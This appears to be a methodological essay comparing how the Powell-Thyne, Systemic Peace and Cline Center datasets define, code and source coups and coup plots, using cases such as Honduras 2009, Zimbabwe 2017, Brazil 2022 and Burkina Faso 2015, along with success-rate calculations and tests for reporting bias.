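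There is more disagreement about whether a coup requires at least the threat of force. De Bruin says scholars broadly agree that coups involve the use or threat of force, but Powell and Thyne's definition mentions neither. They mention force only to explain that violence need not occur. In practice the difference may be small, because people rarely remove a president illegally without at least implying that soldiers will support them. The case of the forged medical report would still be a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition if the vice president was openly trying to take power.

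### How the legality test works

Powell and Thyne rejected 45 candidate events because they were not illegal. They require illegality because people who are free to organize will put pressure on their leaders, which is part of ordinary politics. In 2008, during mass protests in Thailand, General Anupong Paochinda bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai Wongsawat to resign. Powell and Thyne regard this as a legal attempt to influence politics, so they do not count it.

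A general who commands an army can threaten a prime minister by giving advice, especially in a country where soldiers have often overthrown governments. The same words might be an opinion if the troops stayed in their barracks and an ultimatum if tanks surrounded the prime minister's office. A coder therefore needs to know what the general said, what the troops were doing, and what would have happened if the prime minister had refused.

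Syria in 1962 shows why a coder may need to divide an event into steps. Premier Bashir al-Azmeh announced his cabinet's resignation, and Khaled al-Azm took office after winning a vote of confidence in the assembly. Al-Azm quickly dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne judge that these moves followed the constitution, although they greatly increased al-Azm's power. They add that his later attempt to take control unconstitutionally was not a coup either, because he was already the leader.

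The premier's accession and rule by decree fail the test for means because they were legal, and his later power grab fails the test for target. Under the Cline Center's definition, that power grab could have been an auto-coup, but the Marshalls do not include it among their self-coups.

Neither example involves a serious dispute over the law. Powell and Thyne do not explain in their article how to code a removal if lawyers disagree about its legality, or if a court approves it afterward. Honduras and Zimbabwe raise both problems.

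### Honduras, 2009

On June 28, 2009, Honduran soldiers stormed the presidential residence, arrested President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress then appointed its head, Roberto Micheletti, to complete Zelaya's term, and the Supreme Court ratified the removal. Supporters of the removal accused Zelaya of trying to abolish the ban on presidents serving a second term.

The soldiers had a judicial warrant to arrest Zelaya. But in *Honduras*, an analysis for the American Society of International Law, the lawyer Doug Cassel argued that they exceeded the warrant and violated an express provision of the Honduran constitution when they sent Zelaya abroad. On this account, the expulsion that ended his presidency was illegal, even if the arrest was legal.

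Others disputed that it was a military coup. A day after the removal, Palmer (2009), in *Spinning…When a President who Seeks Dictatorial Powers in an Illegal Move*, questioned whether that label suited the removal of a president by Congress and the Supreme Court. The Law Library of Congress, a research service for US lawmakers, later concluded that the Honduran courts and Congress had applied the country's law in the case against Zelaya. Opinio Juris' *The (Arguably) Legal Coup in Honduras* (2009) gave a good reason not to rely too heavily on that conclusion, which was largely formal because it accepted any interpretation of Honduran law if the authorities had followed the right procedures.

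Even specialists can have trouble establishing which rules were in force. Cassel (2009) corrected his analysis in a revised version of *Honduras* that October because he had overlooked the repeal of a constitutional article six years earlier. A coder classifying hundreds of events in dozens of countries is unlikely to do better. Most events are obviously illegal, so this will not matter, but a disputed case may require advice from someone who knows the country's law.

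The Powell-Thyne data list the removal of Honduras's president as a successful coup. State insiders removed the chief executive, and the expulsion was illegal even if the arrest was not. The event also meets the Cline Center's criteria, since expelling a president without legal authority is an irregular means of removal.

Marshall and Marshall classify Zelaya's removal as a resignation caused by poor performance or loss of authority. This is hard to defend because they begin their own entry by stating that the military "ousted" him, and they do not mention a resignation. They accept that the planned referendum was illegal and emphasize that Congress followed constitutional procedure in choosing Micheletti, but choosing a successor properly does not make the removal legal.

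### Zimbabwe, 2017

On November 6, 2017, President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed Vice President Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to help a party faction led by Mugabe's wife, Grace. General Constantine Chiwenga, the commander of the armed forces, then took Mugabe into custody. Mugabe lost the leadership of the ruling party and faced impeachment. He resigned on November 21, and Mnangagwa replaced him.

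Mugabe's resignation, the last step, came while the army had him under its control, and Zimbabwe's constitution lets only the president authorize a deployment of the armed forces. The resignation looked constitutional because a president may resign and a parliament may threaten to impeach one, but it would be a mistake to judge the letter without considering how the army obtained it.

The Powell-Thyne data count this as another successful coup, and it also meets the Cline Center's criteria. The Marshalls again record a resignation. They describe that category as covering leaders forced out by growing public discontent and demonstrations, but their entry on Zimbabwe mentions only the factional struggle, the general's intervention and the threat of impeachment.

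The Marshalls may have had another reason for excluding both cases. They write that coerced resignations do not bring a substantive change in the regime's leadership, which their definition of a coup requires. Mnangagwa had been Mugabe's vice president until two weeks earlier, and Micheletti was already the head of Congress. But if they applied this condition consistently, they would also have to remove many coups in which one member of a ruling group replaces another.

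### Approval after the fact

On November 24, 2017, three days after Mugabe resigned, a High Court judge ruled that the Zimbabwean army had acted constitutionally. If coders had to accept that ruling, the army's action would no longer count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. Zelaya's removal would not count either if coders had to accept the Honduran Supreme Court's approval of it.

If a dataset accepted every ruling that a takeover was legal, it would exclude some successful coups. Once perpetrators control the capital, judges and legislators may support them out of conviction, out of fear or because the old leader is clearly not coming back. Perpetrators who fail have no chance to obtain such a ruling, so similar attempts that failed would stay in the data, and the success rate would appear lower than it was.

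Ignoring local courts is also a problem, because foreign researchers then end up deciding what another country's constitution means. Smith and Borba note that some constitutions make the military a guardian of the political order. An intervention that is plainly illegal in one country may therefore have at least an arguable legal basis in another.

The most sensible approach is to judge the removal under the law in force when it happened, because otherwise perpetrators could make any coup legal by writing a new constitution afterward. A court order issued beforehand is good evidence of legality, but only for the acts it authorizes, so the Honduran warrant could justify an arrest but not an expulsion. A later ruling deserves less weight, particularly if soldiers were already in control when the judges heard the case.

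Under this approach, an unfair removal is not necessarily a coup. In June 2012, Paraguay's Congress impeached President Fernando Lugo in two days and gave him two hours to prepare a defense. Many Paraguayans evidently suspected a coup, since the impeachment produced the country's second-highest peak in Google searches for *golpe de estado*. But Congress used a procedure in the constitution, and the Supreme Court and the electoral court upheld the result. The haste is a strong reason to criticize the impeachment, but not enough to make it illegal.

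### When governments use the label

Marsteintredet and Malamud warn against confusing coups with legal ways of replacing a government, partly because calling an event a coup can trigger international sanctions and calling it an impeachment should not. After Zelaya's removal, the Organization of American States suspended Honduras, and the United States and European governments suspended aid. Governments that want to keep relations unchanged therefore have a motive to avoid calling an event a coup.

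US foreign aid law includes a definition of a coup. Section 7008 of the annual act that funds the State Department and foreign operations bars most direct aid to a government after a military coup or decree deposes the country's "duly elected head of government". Since the 2012 budget year, the ban has also applied to coups or decrees in which the military plays "a decisive role". Aid can resume once the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office.

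This definition is narrower than all three academic ones in some respects. It excludes coups against unelected rulers, coups that civilians carry out without the military, and self-coups, since nobody deposes the head of government in a self-coup. But the phrase "a decisive role" can cover an event in which civilians act first and soldiers settle the outcome. Honduras would have been a strong candidate under that wording, since soldiers physically removed Zelaya before Congress replaced him.

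On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, forced out President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. The army's role was clearly decisive. At the time, the United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. Later that month, the State Department said the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that doing so was not in the national interest. In October the administration held back some aircraft and other weapons, but it presented this as a policy choice and still made no finding that a coup had occurred.

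The administration declined to apply the definition to Morsi's removal, so it did not need to show that the removal was legal or that the army's role was minor. A coder should therefore not treat the lack of an official US finding as evidence that no coup took place.

The African Union has been inconsistent about coups. In the forum by Powell and colleagues, Mwita Chacha notes that it recognized Morsi's removal as a coup and suspended Egypt. It then accepted al-Sisi as president after he won the 2014 election, although its own rules bar people who seize power from standing in the election meant to restore constitutional rule. In 2017 it avoided calling Mugabe's removal a coup. A dataset based on formal use of the label in official statements would therefore include Egypt if its compilers followed the African Union but not if they followed the United States, and would leave out Zimbabwe in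 either case.

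## When a plot becomes an attempt and an attempt a success

After establishing who acted, against whom and by what means, a coder has to decide how far the perpetrators got. Powell and Thyne quote the political scientist Claude Welch, who in 1970 called a coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date". They point out that Welch was describing successful coups, which are easy to spot because the country has a new leader. Failed attempts are harder to identify, and plots are harder still, because people outside the conspiracy may see nothing.

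### Overt attempts

Powell and Thyne follow Samuel Finer in requiring an attempt to be both overt and "actual". An actual attempt is more than an allegation that someone made afterward, for instance in a trial.

Powell and Thyne give two reasons for leaving plots out. Large news organizations often consider them too minor to report, so any list of plots would have gaps. Governments also have a motive to invent or exaggerate them. Powell and Thyne quote Harvey Kebschull's 1994 warning that a reported plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that helps a regime impose emergency rule or suppress a particular group.

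Outsiders can seldom tell whether a government's claim of a coup plot is true. In April 2009 the Ethiopian government announced that it had foiled a coup attempt by members of Ginbot 7, an opposition group. The group called this a "baseless accusation". In February 2006 President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo of the Philippines declared a state of emergency over an alleged military coup. SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center's event list codes both events as conspiracies. Arroyo's declaration is the kind of measure Kebschull had in mind, although a plot may be real even when it suits the government.

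Powell and Thyne rejected 167 candidate events because nobody had openly tried to take control. The only larger category of rejected events was the 171 for which they found no evidence at all. One of the 167 was an alleged coup plot in Haiti, over which the government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000. The officers were state insiders, so they would have qualified as perpetrators. But they had not moved against the government, and Powell and Thyne could not tell whether they ever would have.

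Kebschull's warning is a good reason not to treat every official announcement as fact, but a weaker reason to discard all plots, since some are well documented. Leaving plots out also makes it harder to study how governments prevent coups. Suppose two countries have equally many plotters, but one has a better intelligence service and arrests its plotters before they act. The Powell-Thyne data would show no coup attempts in that country, and a researcher might conclude that nobody there had wanted to overthrow the government.

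An overt attempt doesn't have to involve soldiers. On January 23, 2019, Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's legislature, declared himself acting president, and the Cline Center data list this as an attempted coup. Last-minute arrests are harder to classify. If police stop a convoy of armed officers on its way to the palace, the officers have made a visible move, but newspapers may report only that the government arrested some plotters. The coder could then record a plot because of the government's description.

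### Keeping plots on the list

Each event in the Systemic Peace data has one of four outcome codes: successful coup, attempted coup, plotted coup or alleged coup plot. Marshall and Marshall describe plotted coups as thwarted plots that government officials reported, and alleged coup plots as those that officials alleged, usually with "less formal adjudication procedures". The distinction between the two therefore depends partly on how the government dealt with the people it accused. This makes it much less useful where courts are not independent and judges convict anyone the government puts on trial.

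The four codes let users decide how much uncertainty to accept, since the Marshalls' coverage is less reliable for plots than for attempts. Researchers studying the causes of coup attempts should probably use only the first two. The fourth may be more helpful for studying repression, because a sudden rise in alleged plots could mean either that more people are plotting or that the government is arresting more of its opponents.

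The Cline Center puts all plots in one category, conspiracies. Users can exclude them, but they cannot separate well-documented plots from doubtful ones without reading the sources for each event. The Center describes the category in two slightly different ways. Its codebook, in SamuelRiv's copy, refers to a plot "discovered and disrupted in the planning stages", while its first statement on the January 6 attack refers to coups that "never move beyond the planning stages". Only the second description clearly includes a plot that the plotters abandoned before anyone discovered it.

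Keeping plots under separate codes seems the best of the three approaches, because users can easily remove plots from a dataset but cannot easily reconstruct them if they were left out. However, some users will forget to remove them and so will count a government's accusation of a plot the same as an actual coup attempt.

### Brazil, 2022

In October 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost an election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, but his term ran until the end of the year. Prosecutors later alleged that he used those weeks to plan a coup. They said he discussed a draft decree for overturning the result with the heads of the armed forces, and that the plot included plans to kill Lula. The commanders of the army and the air force refused to take part. On January 8, 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters vandalized government buildings in the capital, Brasília, and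 called for Lula's removal.

The Cline Center first coded the December 2022 plot in Brazil as an attempted coup, then changed it to a conspiracy in version 2.1.3 of its data, released in February 2024, without giving a reason in the release notes. The new label fits the absence of any open move by the armed forces, but a coder could also defend the original one because some of the plotters had gone beyond making plans. Brazil's federal police found that on December 15, soldiers from the army's special forces secretly took up positions in Brasília to seize or kill Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, and then called the operation off. The Supreme Court convicted members of the group in November 2025.

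In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. According to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026), the court also convicted him of belonging to an armed criminal group, trying to abolish democratic rule by violence, and two counts of damage, one of them to protected heritage. The Cline Center released two versions of its data in February 2026, after the verdict, and its notes on them list no change to the entry for December 2022.

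The court and the Cline Center can both be right, because they use "attempt" for different purposes. Brazil's penal code makes it a crime to try to depose the legitimate government by violence or serious threat, even if the attempt comes nowhere near succeeding. Lawmakers have a good reason to let courts act early, because the perpetrators of a successful coup may control the prosecutors. Even so, the judges disagreed about where preparation ends. Luiz Fux, the only judge on the five-member panel who voted to acquit Bolsonaro, argued that the law does not punish mere preparation.

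The court also considered a longer series of events. The two counts of damage concern the riots of January 2023, whereas the Cline Center's entry is for December 2022. The judges had to decide whether particular people were guilty, and they could use seized documents and the commanders' testimony. A coder has to classify hundreds of events in many countries, mostly from published reports, and needs a threshold that other coders would apply in the same way.

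The Powell-Thyne data would exclude the December plot because the soldiers' operation was covert, not overt, and because the plotters wanted to keep the sitting chief executive, Bolsonaro, in power. If the army had supported him and sent tanks into Brasília, the event would have been a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne also exclude. The Marshalls' self-coup indicator would not apply either, because Bolsonaro never imposed an autocratic regime.

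Read literally, Powell and Thyne's second condition would also require a coder to ignore evidence from Bolsonaro's trial. This seems too strict. The condition makes sense for show trials, but evidence tested by an independent court is often better than the news reports on which coup datasets usually rely. A coder could use the trial record to establish what happened and then decide whether anyone had made a visible move. For Brazil in December 2022, the coder would probably still find no such move, because the soldiers acted in secret and withdrew.

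Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest because of poor health, and the sentence may be shortened. The Straits Times reported on December 6 that six Supreme Court justices had voted to uphold a law that changes how judges calculate sentences for attempted coups (*Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's prison term*, 2026). The justices can vote until December 15, and the court has yet to decide how much shorter Bolsonaro's sentence would be. He has also asked the court to undo the sentence, but on November 12 the prosecutor-general urged it not to hear that request (The Rio Times, *Brazil Prosecutor Opposes Bolsonaro Review*, 2026).

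A shorter prison sentence would not affect how a dataset classifies the event. Even an acquittal might not, since a court can acquit on procedural grounds without casting doubt on the evidence of a plot.

### How long the perpetrators must hold power

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that goes back to William Thompson's work in 1973 and that many other scholars have used. Their current data page adds the words "or their agents", so a coup also succeeds if the generals install a civilian president and give the orders themselves.

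Marshall and Marshall require a month of effective authority, but the Cline Center sets no minimum period. According to the codebook text that SamuelRiv reproduces, a coup is "realized" if it removes or displaces its target, or ends the target's power to govern the country. A coup can therefore succeed in the Cline Center data even if someone other than the plotters ends up in power.

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and declared a state of emergency. Their takeover collapsed after three days, and Gorbachev returned to Moscow. Powell and Thyne use this case to explain why a coup should not count as successful just because the perpetrators briefly depose the leader. The takeover also falls well short of the Marshalls' test for success.

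The Cline Center's rule is harder to apply to the Soviet case. Gorbachev could not direct the government for three days, but a coder might reasonably say that a coup "ends" a leader's ability to govern only if the leader does not get it back. Other entries in SamuelRiv's copy of the event list do not settle the question:

- A 2015 takeover in Burkina Faso is listed as realized, although the president was back in office about a week later.
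- Events on February 13, 1976, and May 30, 1981, are listed as attempts, although the entries state that the leader died. Soldiers killed Murtala Muhammed of Nigeria and Ziaur Rahman of Bangladesh on those dates.

Killing a president ends his ability to govern. In the two fatal cases, the coders may have looked at whether the rest of the government survived. That would be sensible, but it is not what the codebook's wording suggests.

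### A week in Burkina Faso

The 2015 takeover in Burkina Faso is a difficult case for Powell and Thyne's rule because it lasted almost exactly as long as the rule requires. On September 16, members of the presidential guard detained the interim president, Michel Kafando, and his prime minister. The next day they announced that General Gilbert Diendéré would lead the country. Army units that opposed the takeover had entered the capital by September 22, and Kafando returned to office on September 23.

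The perpetrators held power for seven days if the coder starts counting when the guards detained Kafando, so the coup succeeded. Starting with the announcement of a new government gives six days, which makes the coup a failure. It is also doubtful whether Diendéré still controlled the country once hostile troops were in the capital. In their definition of success, Powell and Thyne don't say when to start counting or how much control is enough. For most coups this makes no difference, because the perpetrators either lose within hours or stay for months.

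Under the Marshalls' rule, Diendéré's takeover clearly failed, because it lasted much less than a month. But takeovers that last about 30 days are still hard to classify. The rule also puts a junta that governed for three weeks in the same category as soldiers whom loyal troops defeated in an hour. A researcher studying whether sanctions or threats from neighboring countries can reverse a coup would find some of the most relevant cases among the coups coded as failures.

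If a junta lasts ten days before loyal troops restore the president, the Powell-Thyne and Cline Center data would list the coup as a success, and the Systemic Peace data would list it as a failure. The Cline Center could also code the president's return as a second coup, a counter-coup, but a coder would have to decide whether restoring a lawful president involves irregular means. SamuelRiv's copy of the data lists no counter-coup for Kafando's return.

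The table shows what the three rules imply for takeovers of different lengths.

| Takeover | Powell-Thyne data | Systemic Peace data | Cline Center data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union 1991, three days | Failed | Failed | Unclear, because Gorbachev lost control only briefly |
| Burkina Faso 2015, six or seven days | Depends on when the count starts | Failed | Realized |
| Imagined junta, ten days | Successful | Failed | Realized |
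| Mauritania 2005, about 20 months | Successful | Successful | Realized |

None of the three outcome codes shows how long a takeover lasted. If the datasets recorded the number of days, users could set their own threshold for success, and coders could list the Burkina Faso case as a takeover of six or seven days without having to choose between two categories.

### Judging success by what the plotters wanted

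Powell and Thyne admit that their one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary" and consider Rosemary O'Kane's alternative stronger in theory. O'Kane counts a coup as successful if it leads to the "installation in power of a government of the conspirators' own choosing". This test depends on what the conspirators achieved, so coders don't have to justify a cutoff of seven days rather than six.

Powell and Thyne nevertheless reject O'Kane's test because it assumes that plotters want to choose the next government, when they may only want to remove a leader or change the political system. Their example is Mauritania, where soldiers overthrew President Maaouya Ould Sid'Ahmed Taya in August 2005. The coup led to elections, and its leaders barred members of the military from running. In Powell and Thyne's view, the military ended Taya's rule without installing a government of its own choosing, so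 the test would give the wrong result.

The example is less convincing than it seems, because the conspirators had certainly chosen the military council under Ely Ould Mohamed Vall that governed Mauritania before the elections. The coup fails O'Kane's test only if the test concerns the government that eventually replaced the council, rather than the first government after the coup.

Powell and Thyne's broader objection is stronger. To decide whether a government was of the plotters' own choosing, a coder may need to know what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be defending democracy and freedom. If a general hands power to a civilian after two months, the civilian may be the general's preferred candidate or a compromise accepted under pressure. Two coders could read the same reports and disagree about this, but they would probably agree on whether the general had been in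 charge for a week.

The Marshalls also include a coup's results in their definition by requiring a substantial change in leadership and policies. This requirement fits failed attempts poorly, and it can conflict with the rule for coding success. That rule requires only a month of effective authority, and a new government may not have changed any important policy by then. A coder who applied both rules literally might find that a seizure of power had succeeded before it qualified as a coup.

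### What the thresholds do to the success rate

The success rate is the number of successful coups divided by the number of events on the list, so both thresholds affect it. Including plots lowers the rate because it adds events but no successes. Requiring coup leaders to hold power for longer also lowers it because some successes are then coded as failures.

| Events counted | Successful | Total | Success rate |
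|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center data, without conspiracies | 472 | 880 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center data, with conspiracies | 472 | 1,161 | 40.7% |
| Original Powell-Thyne data | 227 | 457 | 49.7% |

Users can easily include plots by accident. According to the Cline Center's variable list, the variable "unrealized" marks both failed attempts and plots, so a user who treats every unrealized event as a failed coup will get the lower success rate. The column for event type distinguishes the two, but it can contain errors. In February 2026 the Cline Center mistakenly labeled an event from the previous November as a conspiracy and corrected the label a week later.

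Counting plots would change the Powell-Thyne data even more. Adding the 167 events that Powell and Thyne rejected because there was no overt attempt would bring their list to 624 events and lower the success rate to 36.4 percent, without any change in the coups themselves. The lower rate may be closer to the chance that a plot will eventually succeed, but the true chance is probably lower still because many plots never become public.

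The success rate also changes as researchers search more thoroughly. In early 2024 the Cline Center had recorded 443 realized coups, 352 attempts and 205 conspiracies, a success rate of 55.7 percent without conspiracies and 44.3 percent with them. Since then the data have gained a net 29 realized coups, 56 attempts and 76 conspiracies, and both rates have fallen. Earlier scholars had already found most of the successful coups, so a new search mainly turns up failures and plots. A falling success rate between two versions of a dataset is therefore poor evidence that coups have become less effective.

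Without conspiracies, the success rate in the Cline Center data is 53.6 percent, about four percentage points higher than in the original Powell-Thyne data. The Cline Center doesn't require a takeover to last a minimum time, which may explain part of the gap. Powell and Thyne would have had the same rate if they had counted 18 of their 230 failed attempts as successes. But the two datasets cover different years and kinds of perpetrator, and the Cline Center includes self-coups, which usually succeed. Only a comparison of individual events could show how much of the gap comes from short-lived takeovers.

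Borderline cases affect success rates more when a researcher looks at a single region or a short period. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 coup attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded, or 67 percent, well above the average for the full period they studied. If the plotters in one of those 12 had held power for six days instead of the required seven, the attempt would have counted as a failure and the rate would have been 61 percent. In Europe, where 4 of 12 attempts succeeded, reclassifying one success as a failure would have lowered the rate from 33 to 25 percent.

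## Building the event list and why the lists disagree

Coders can apply a definition only to events that somebody recorded. Compilers of coup data therefore have to choose which sources to search as well as which events to count, so two teams with identical definitions could still produce different lists. In practice, most teams have searched the same sources, partly because each new list draws on older ones.

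### From 2,141 candidates to 457 coups

Powell and Thyne started from other scholars' datasets rather than from newspapers. They merged the 14 datasets whose definitions they had compared, which produced 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006. Many entries had no month or day. They matched 882 of these to entries with fuller dates, which left 1,259 events to check.

Two or more datasets agreed on the exact date and outcome of 377 of the 1,259 events, so Powell and Thyne could easily confirm these in historical documents. That left 882 doubtful events, which matches the earlier figure of 882 only by coincidence. They searched dozens of sources for these, mainly the archive of the *New York Times*, the news digest *Keesing's Record of World Events* and the press database LexisNexis. They confirmed 73 and rejected 809.

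| Reason for rejection | Events | Share of the 809 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that the event happened | 171 | 21.1% |
| No overt attempt to take control | 167 | 20.6% |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 | 18.9% |
| Unclear which event the source meant | 89 | 11.0% |
| Self-coup | 52 | 6.4% |
| No challenge to the chief executive | 46 | 5.7% |
| Legal attempt | 45 | 5.6% |
| Popular protest | 43 | 5.3% |
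| Assassination attempt | 25 | 3.1% |
| Foreign government or mercenaries | 18 | 2.2% |

The text of the article gives 139 unclear events, which is almost certainly a mistake for 89. The article's table puts the category at 11.0 percent of rejections, which is 89 events, and the ten categories add up to 809 only with that figure. With 139, they would add up to 859, and some events, perhaps the self-coups, would have to belong to two categories. The table also gives the total as 811, a difference too small to matter.

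Most of the "unclear" events probably happened. For example, the political scientist Arthur Banks recorded one successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without a month or day, while other datasets had coups there on three dates that year. Powell and Thyne could not tell which one Banks meant, so they dropped his entry. About four-fifths of their rejections from the lists by Samuel Finer and Rosemary O'Kane are of this kind. A high rejection rate for those lists therefore reflects missing dates more than poor judgment about what a coup is.

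The 171 events without evidence are a bigger worry. Powell and Thyne attribute a few to typing errors, such as a wrong country or year. They suspect others came from a compiler's own knowledge or from foreign-language sources they could not reach. They suggest that Edward Luttwak drew on his foreign policy experience, since more than a quarter of the events they rejected from his list lacked evidence. But they rejected only 20 of his events, so that share is about five events.

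Powell and Thyne's breakdown by source also shows that the events they accepted tended to appear in more datasets. The 14 datasets have 3,355 entries for the 1,259 events. An accepted event appears in nearly five datasets on average, and a rejected one in 1.5. Part of this gap comes from their procedure, because they confirmed most events by starting with those on which at least two datasets agreed. An event that only one scholar had found needed much more evidence to be accepted.

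As a last step, Powell and Thyne searched major media from 1950 to 2010 for mentions of coups. They report seven completely new cases, which matches the increase from 450 confirmed events to the final 457, but they name ten. Seven of the ten date from 2008 to 2010, after the candidate list ends, so the search found only three older coups that the 14 datasets had missed: Seychelles in 1977, Russia in 1991 and Fiji in 2000.

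This could mean that the earlier datasets were almost complete, or that Powell and Thyne searched the same newspapers as earlier scholars. Of the sources they cite for individual events, 77 percent are *New York Times* articles, although they cite that newspaper by default because readers can easily find it.

### The Cline Center's two-source rule

The Cline Center also began with a merged list. Its 2013 version combined the Marshalls' list, Luttwak's list, the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators* by Charles Taylor and David Jodice, a list of government changes in authoritarian regimes, and the center's own event database. According to its archive page, the center reviewed the events in 2020, required at least two sources for each, and removed those that it could not date or that did not meet its definition.

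It also dropped some variables because of low inter-coder reliability, which measures how often people who code the same event separately reach the same answer. It withdrew a spreadsheet of event summaries that lacked proper citations. The codebook appendices report the reliability checks.

These rules are useful, but they don't prevent every error. Two newspapers may print the same news agency's report, so an event with two sources may rest on a single account. Requiring two sources also tends to exclude real events in countries that few journalists cover. Reliability checks test only whether coders read the same evidence in the same way, so a list can pass them with many events missing.

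The Center's revisions have been large. The table follows the Cline Center's version notes; the first total is calculated from the later ones.

| Version | Date | Events | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | November 2020 | 941 | Two-source rule; events added from the Powell-Thyne data |
| 2.1.0 | December 2022 | 975 | 36 events added, two removed |
| 2.1.2 | February 2023 | 981 | Six events from 2022 added |
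| 2.1.3 | February 2024 | 1,000 | 19 events added |
| 2.2.0 | January 2025 | 1,094 | 66 events added from Powell and Thyne's discards, 28 from the annual review |
| 2.2.1 | February 2026 | 1,161 | 47 events added from Colpus, 20 from the annual review |

The 66 discarded events are only about 8 percent of the 809 that Powell and Thyne rejected, surprisingly few given the Cline Center's much wider definition. The most likely explanation is that the Center already had many of the others. For example, Powell and Thyne rejected 276 events from Taylor and Jodice's list, which was one of the Center's original sources.

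The coding of old events can also change. The Cline Center's 2025 update recoded events in Brazil in 1945 and the Congo in 1968, and its 2026 update recoded events in Chad in 1979, Serbia in 2000 and Mali in 2012. A researcher who repeats a 2021 analysis with 2026 data may therefore get a different result even for the same years.

The Powell-Thyne data have grown more slowly. *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne* reports 474 rows for the version that ran to 2015, compared with 457 in the original. Powell and Thyne promised "substantial revisions" in August 2026, but these had not appeared by mid-November, when their data page still carried the same announcement. The page keeps an archive of earlier versions, so users can reproduce older results.

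### Lists built from other lists

*Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* (Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers 2023) shows which sources ten coup datasets used. Many of those sources were other coup datasets, and some datasets drew on each other. Powell and Thyne used Marshall and Marshall's 2007 list as one of their 14 sources. In mid-2011, the Marshalls checked their list against the new Powell-Thyne data and added some cases.

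The Cline Center took events from both. In *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, Aksoy, Carter and Wright used the Powell-Thyne data. Chin, Carter and Wright then used that study's replication data as a starting point for Colpus, and in 2026 the Cline Center added events from Colpus. An event could have been copied from each dataset to the next without anyone finding a new report of it.

Suppose a newspaper in 1965 mistook a barracks brawl for a coup attempt, and one scholar put it on a list. Four datasets that drew on that list might include the event today. A reader who checked all four would think the evidence strong, although it all came from one mistaken article. Similarly, if all four teams began with lists that had missed a real coup, its absence from their datasets is equally weak evidence that it never happened.

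The same problem affects Powell and Thyne's first step, looking for agreement between datasets. Tormod Lunde had used Banks's work as a source, and Patrick McGowan had used Lunde's. If all three list an African coup on the same day, McGowan and Lunde may have copied Banks. Powell and Thyne reduced this risk by looking up the events that the datasets agreed on in historical documents.

Borrowing still has benefits, because a second team often reads the evidence more closely than the first. When the Penn State coders rechecked the Powell-Thyne data, they wrote a short account of each failed attempt with their reasons for classifying it. They also flagged an attempt as possibly staged if all the evidence for it came from the ruler and the ruler's opponents said the ruler had arranged it to get rid of rivals.

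Agreement between two related datasets therefore shows that two teams interpreted an event in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that either team found all the events.

### Tests for reporting bias

Powell and Thyne recognized that Western newspapers might have missed coups in some places and periods. To test for this, they calculated the share of each region's candidate events for which they could find no evidence. Earlier scholars may have had local knowledge or sources in other languages, so if Western newspapers had covered Africa badly, Powell and Thyne should have failed to confirm an unusually large share of the African coups on those scholars' lists.

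The share of unconfirmed events was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant (χ² = 4.27, p = 0.37). Powell and Thyne found no clear trend over time either (r = −0.15, p = 0.25). The 2000s had the fewest unconfirmed events, as one would expect, but the 1950s had the second fewest.

These results reassured them more than they should have, because a test with 171 unconfirmed events across five regions could easily miss a moderate bias. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, later pointed out a more basic flaw. If the earlier scholars relied on the same newspapers, an event that those newspapers ignored never became a candidate. The test compares regions using only listed events, so it cannot detect coups that nobody listed.

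Ben Hammou and colleagues therefore searched again without looking at any coup dataset. They chose Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968 because existing datasets recorded many coups in Syria, few in Jordan and almost none in Saudi Arabia. They read regional newspapers in English and Arabic, histories by area specialists, politicians' and officers' memoirs, and declassified British and American documents. They accepted any event that met at least one current dataset's definition, so that differences in definition would not hide gaps in the sources.

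They found 62 events and compared them with seven datasets: the Powell-Thyne, Systemic Peace and Cline Center data, Colpus, a list by Naunihal Singh, a list by Christian Bjørnskov and Martin Rode, and the Coup Agency and Mechanisms data (CAM), which Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz compiled. Each cell in the table gives successful coups, failed coups and plots, in that order. A dash means the dataset does not cover plots.

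| Dataset | Syria | Jordan | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell-Thyne data | 6 / 3 / – | 0 / 2 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
| Systemic Peace data | 7 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cline Center data | 11 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Singh | 7 / 5 / – | 0 / 1 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
| Bjørnskov and Rode | 6 / 2 / – | 0 / 1 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
| Colpus | 12 / 6 / – | 0 / 2 / – | 1 / 1 / – |
| CAM | 6 / 3 / – | 0 / 2 / – | 0 / 0 / – |
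| Ben Hammou and colleagues | 12 / 6 / 19 | 0 / 2 / 12 | 1 / 1 / 9 |

The new search found 40 plots and rumors, while the Systemic Peace and Cline Center data each had six. Every plot in those two datasets had appeared in the *New York Times* or *Keesing's*, and both omit the plots reported only in specialized sources. One missing case is a serious plot in Saudi Arabia in May 1955, in which Egyptian-trained officers planned to kill members of the royal family and establish a republic. The authorities tried and executed the plotters, but the major Western news sources never mentioned the plot.

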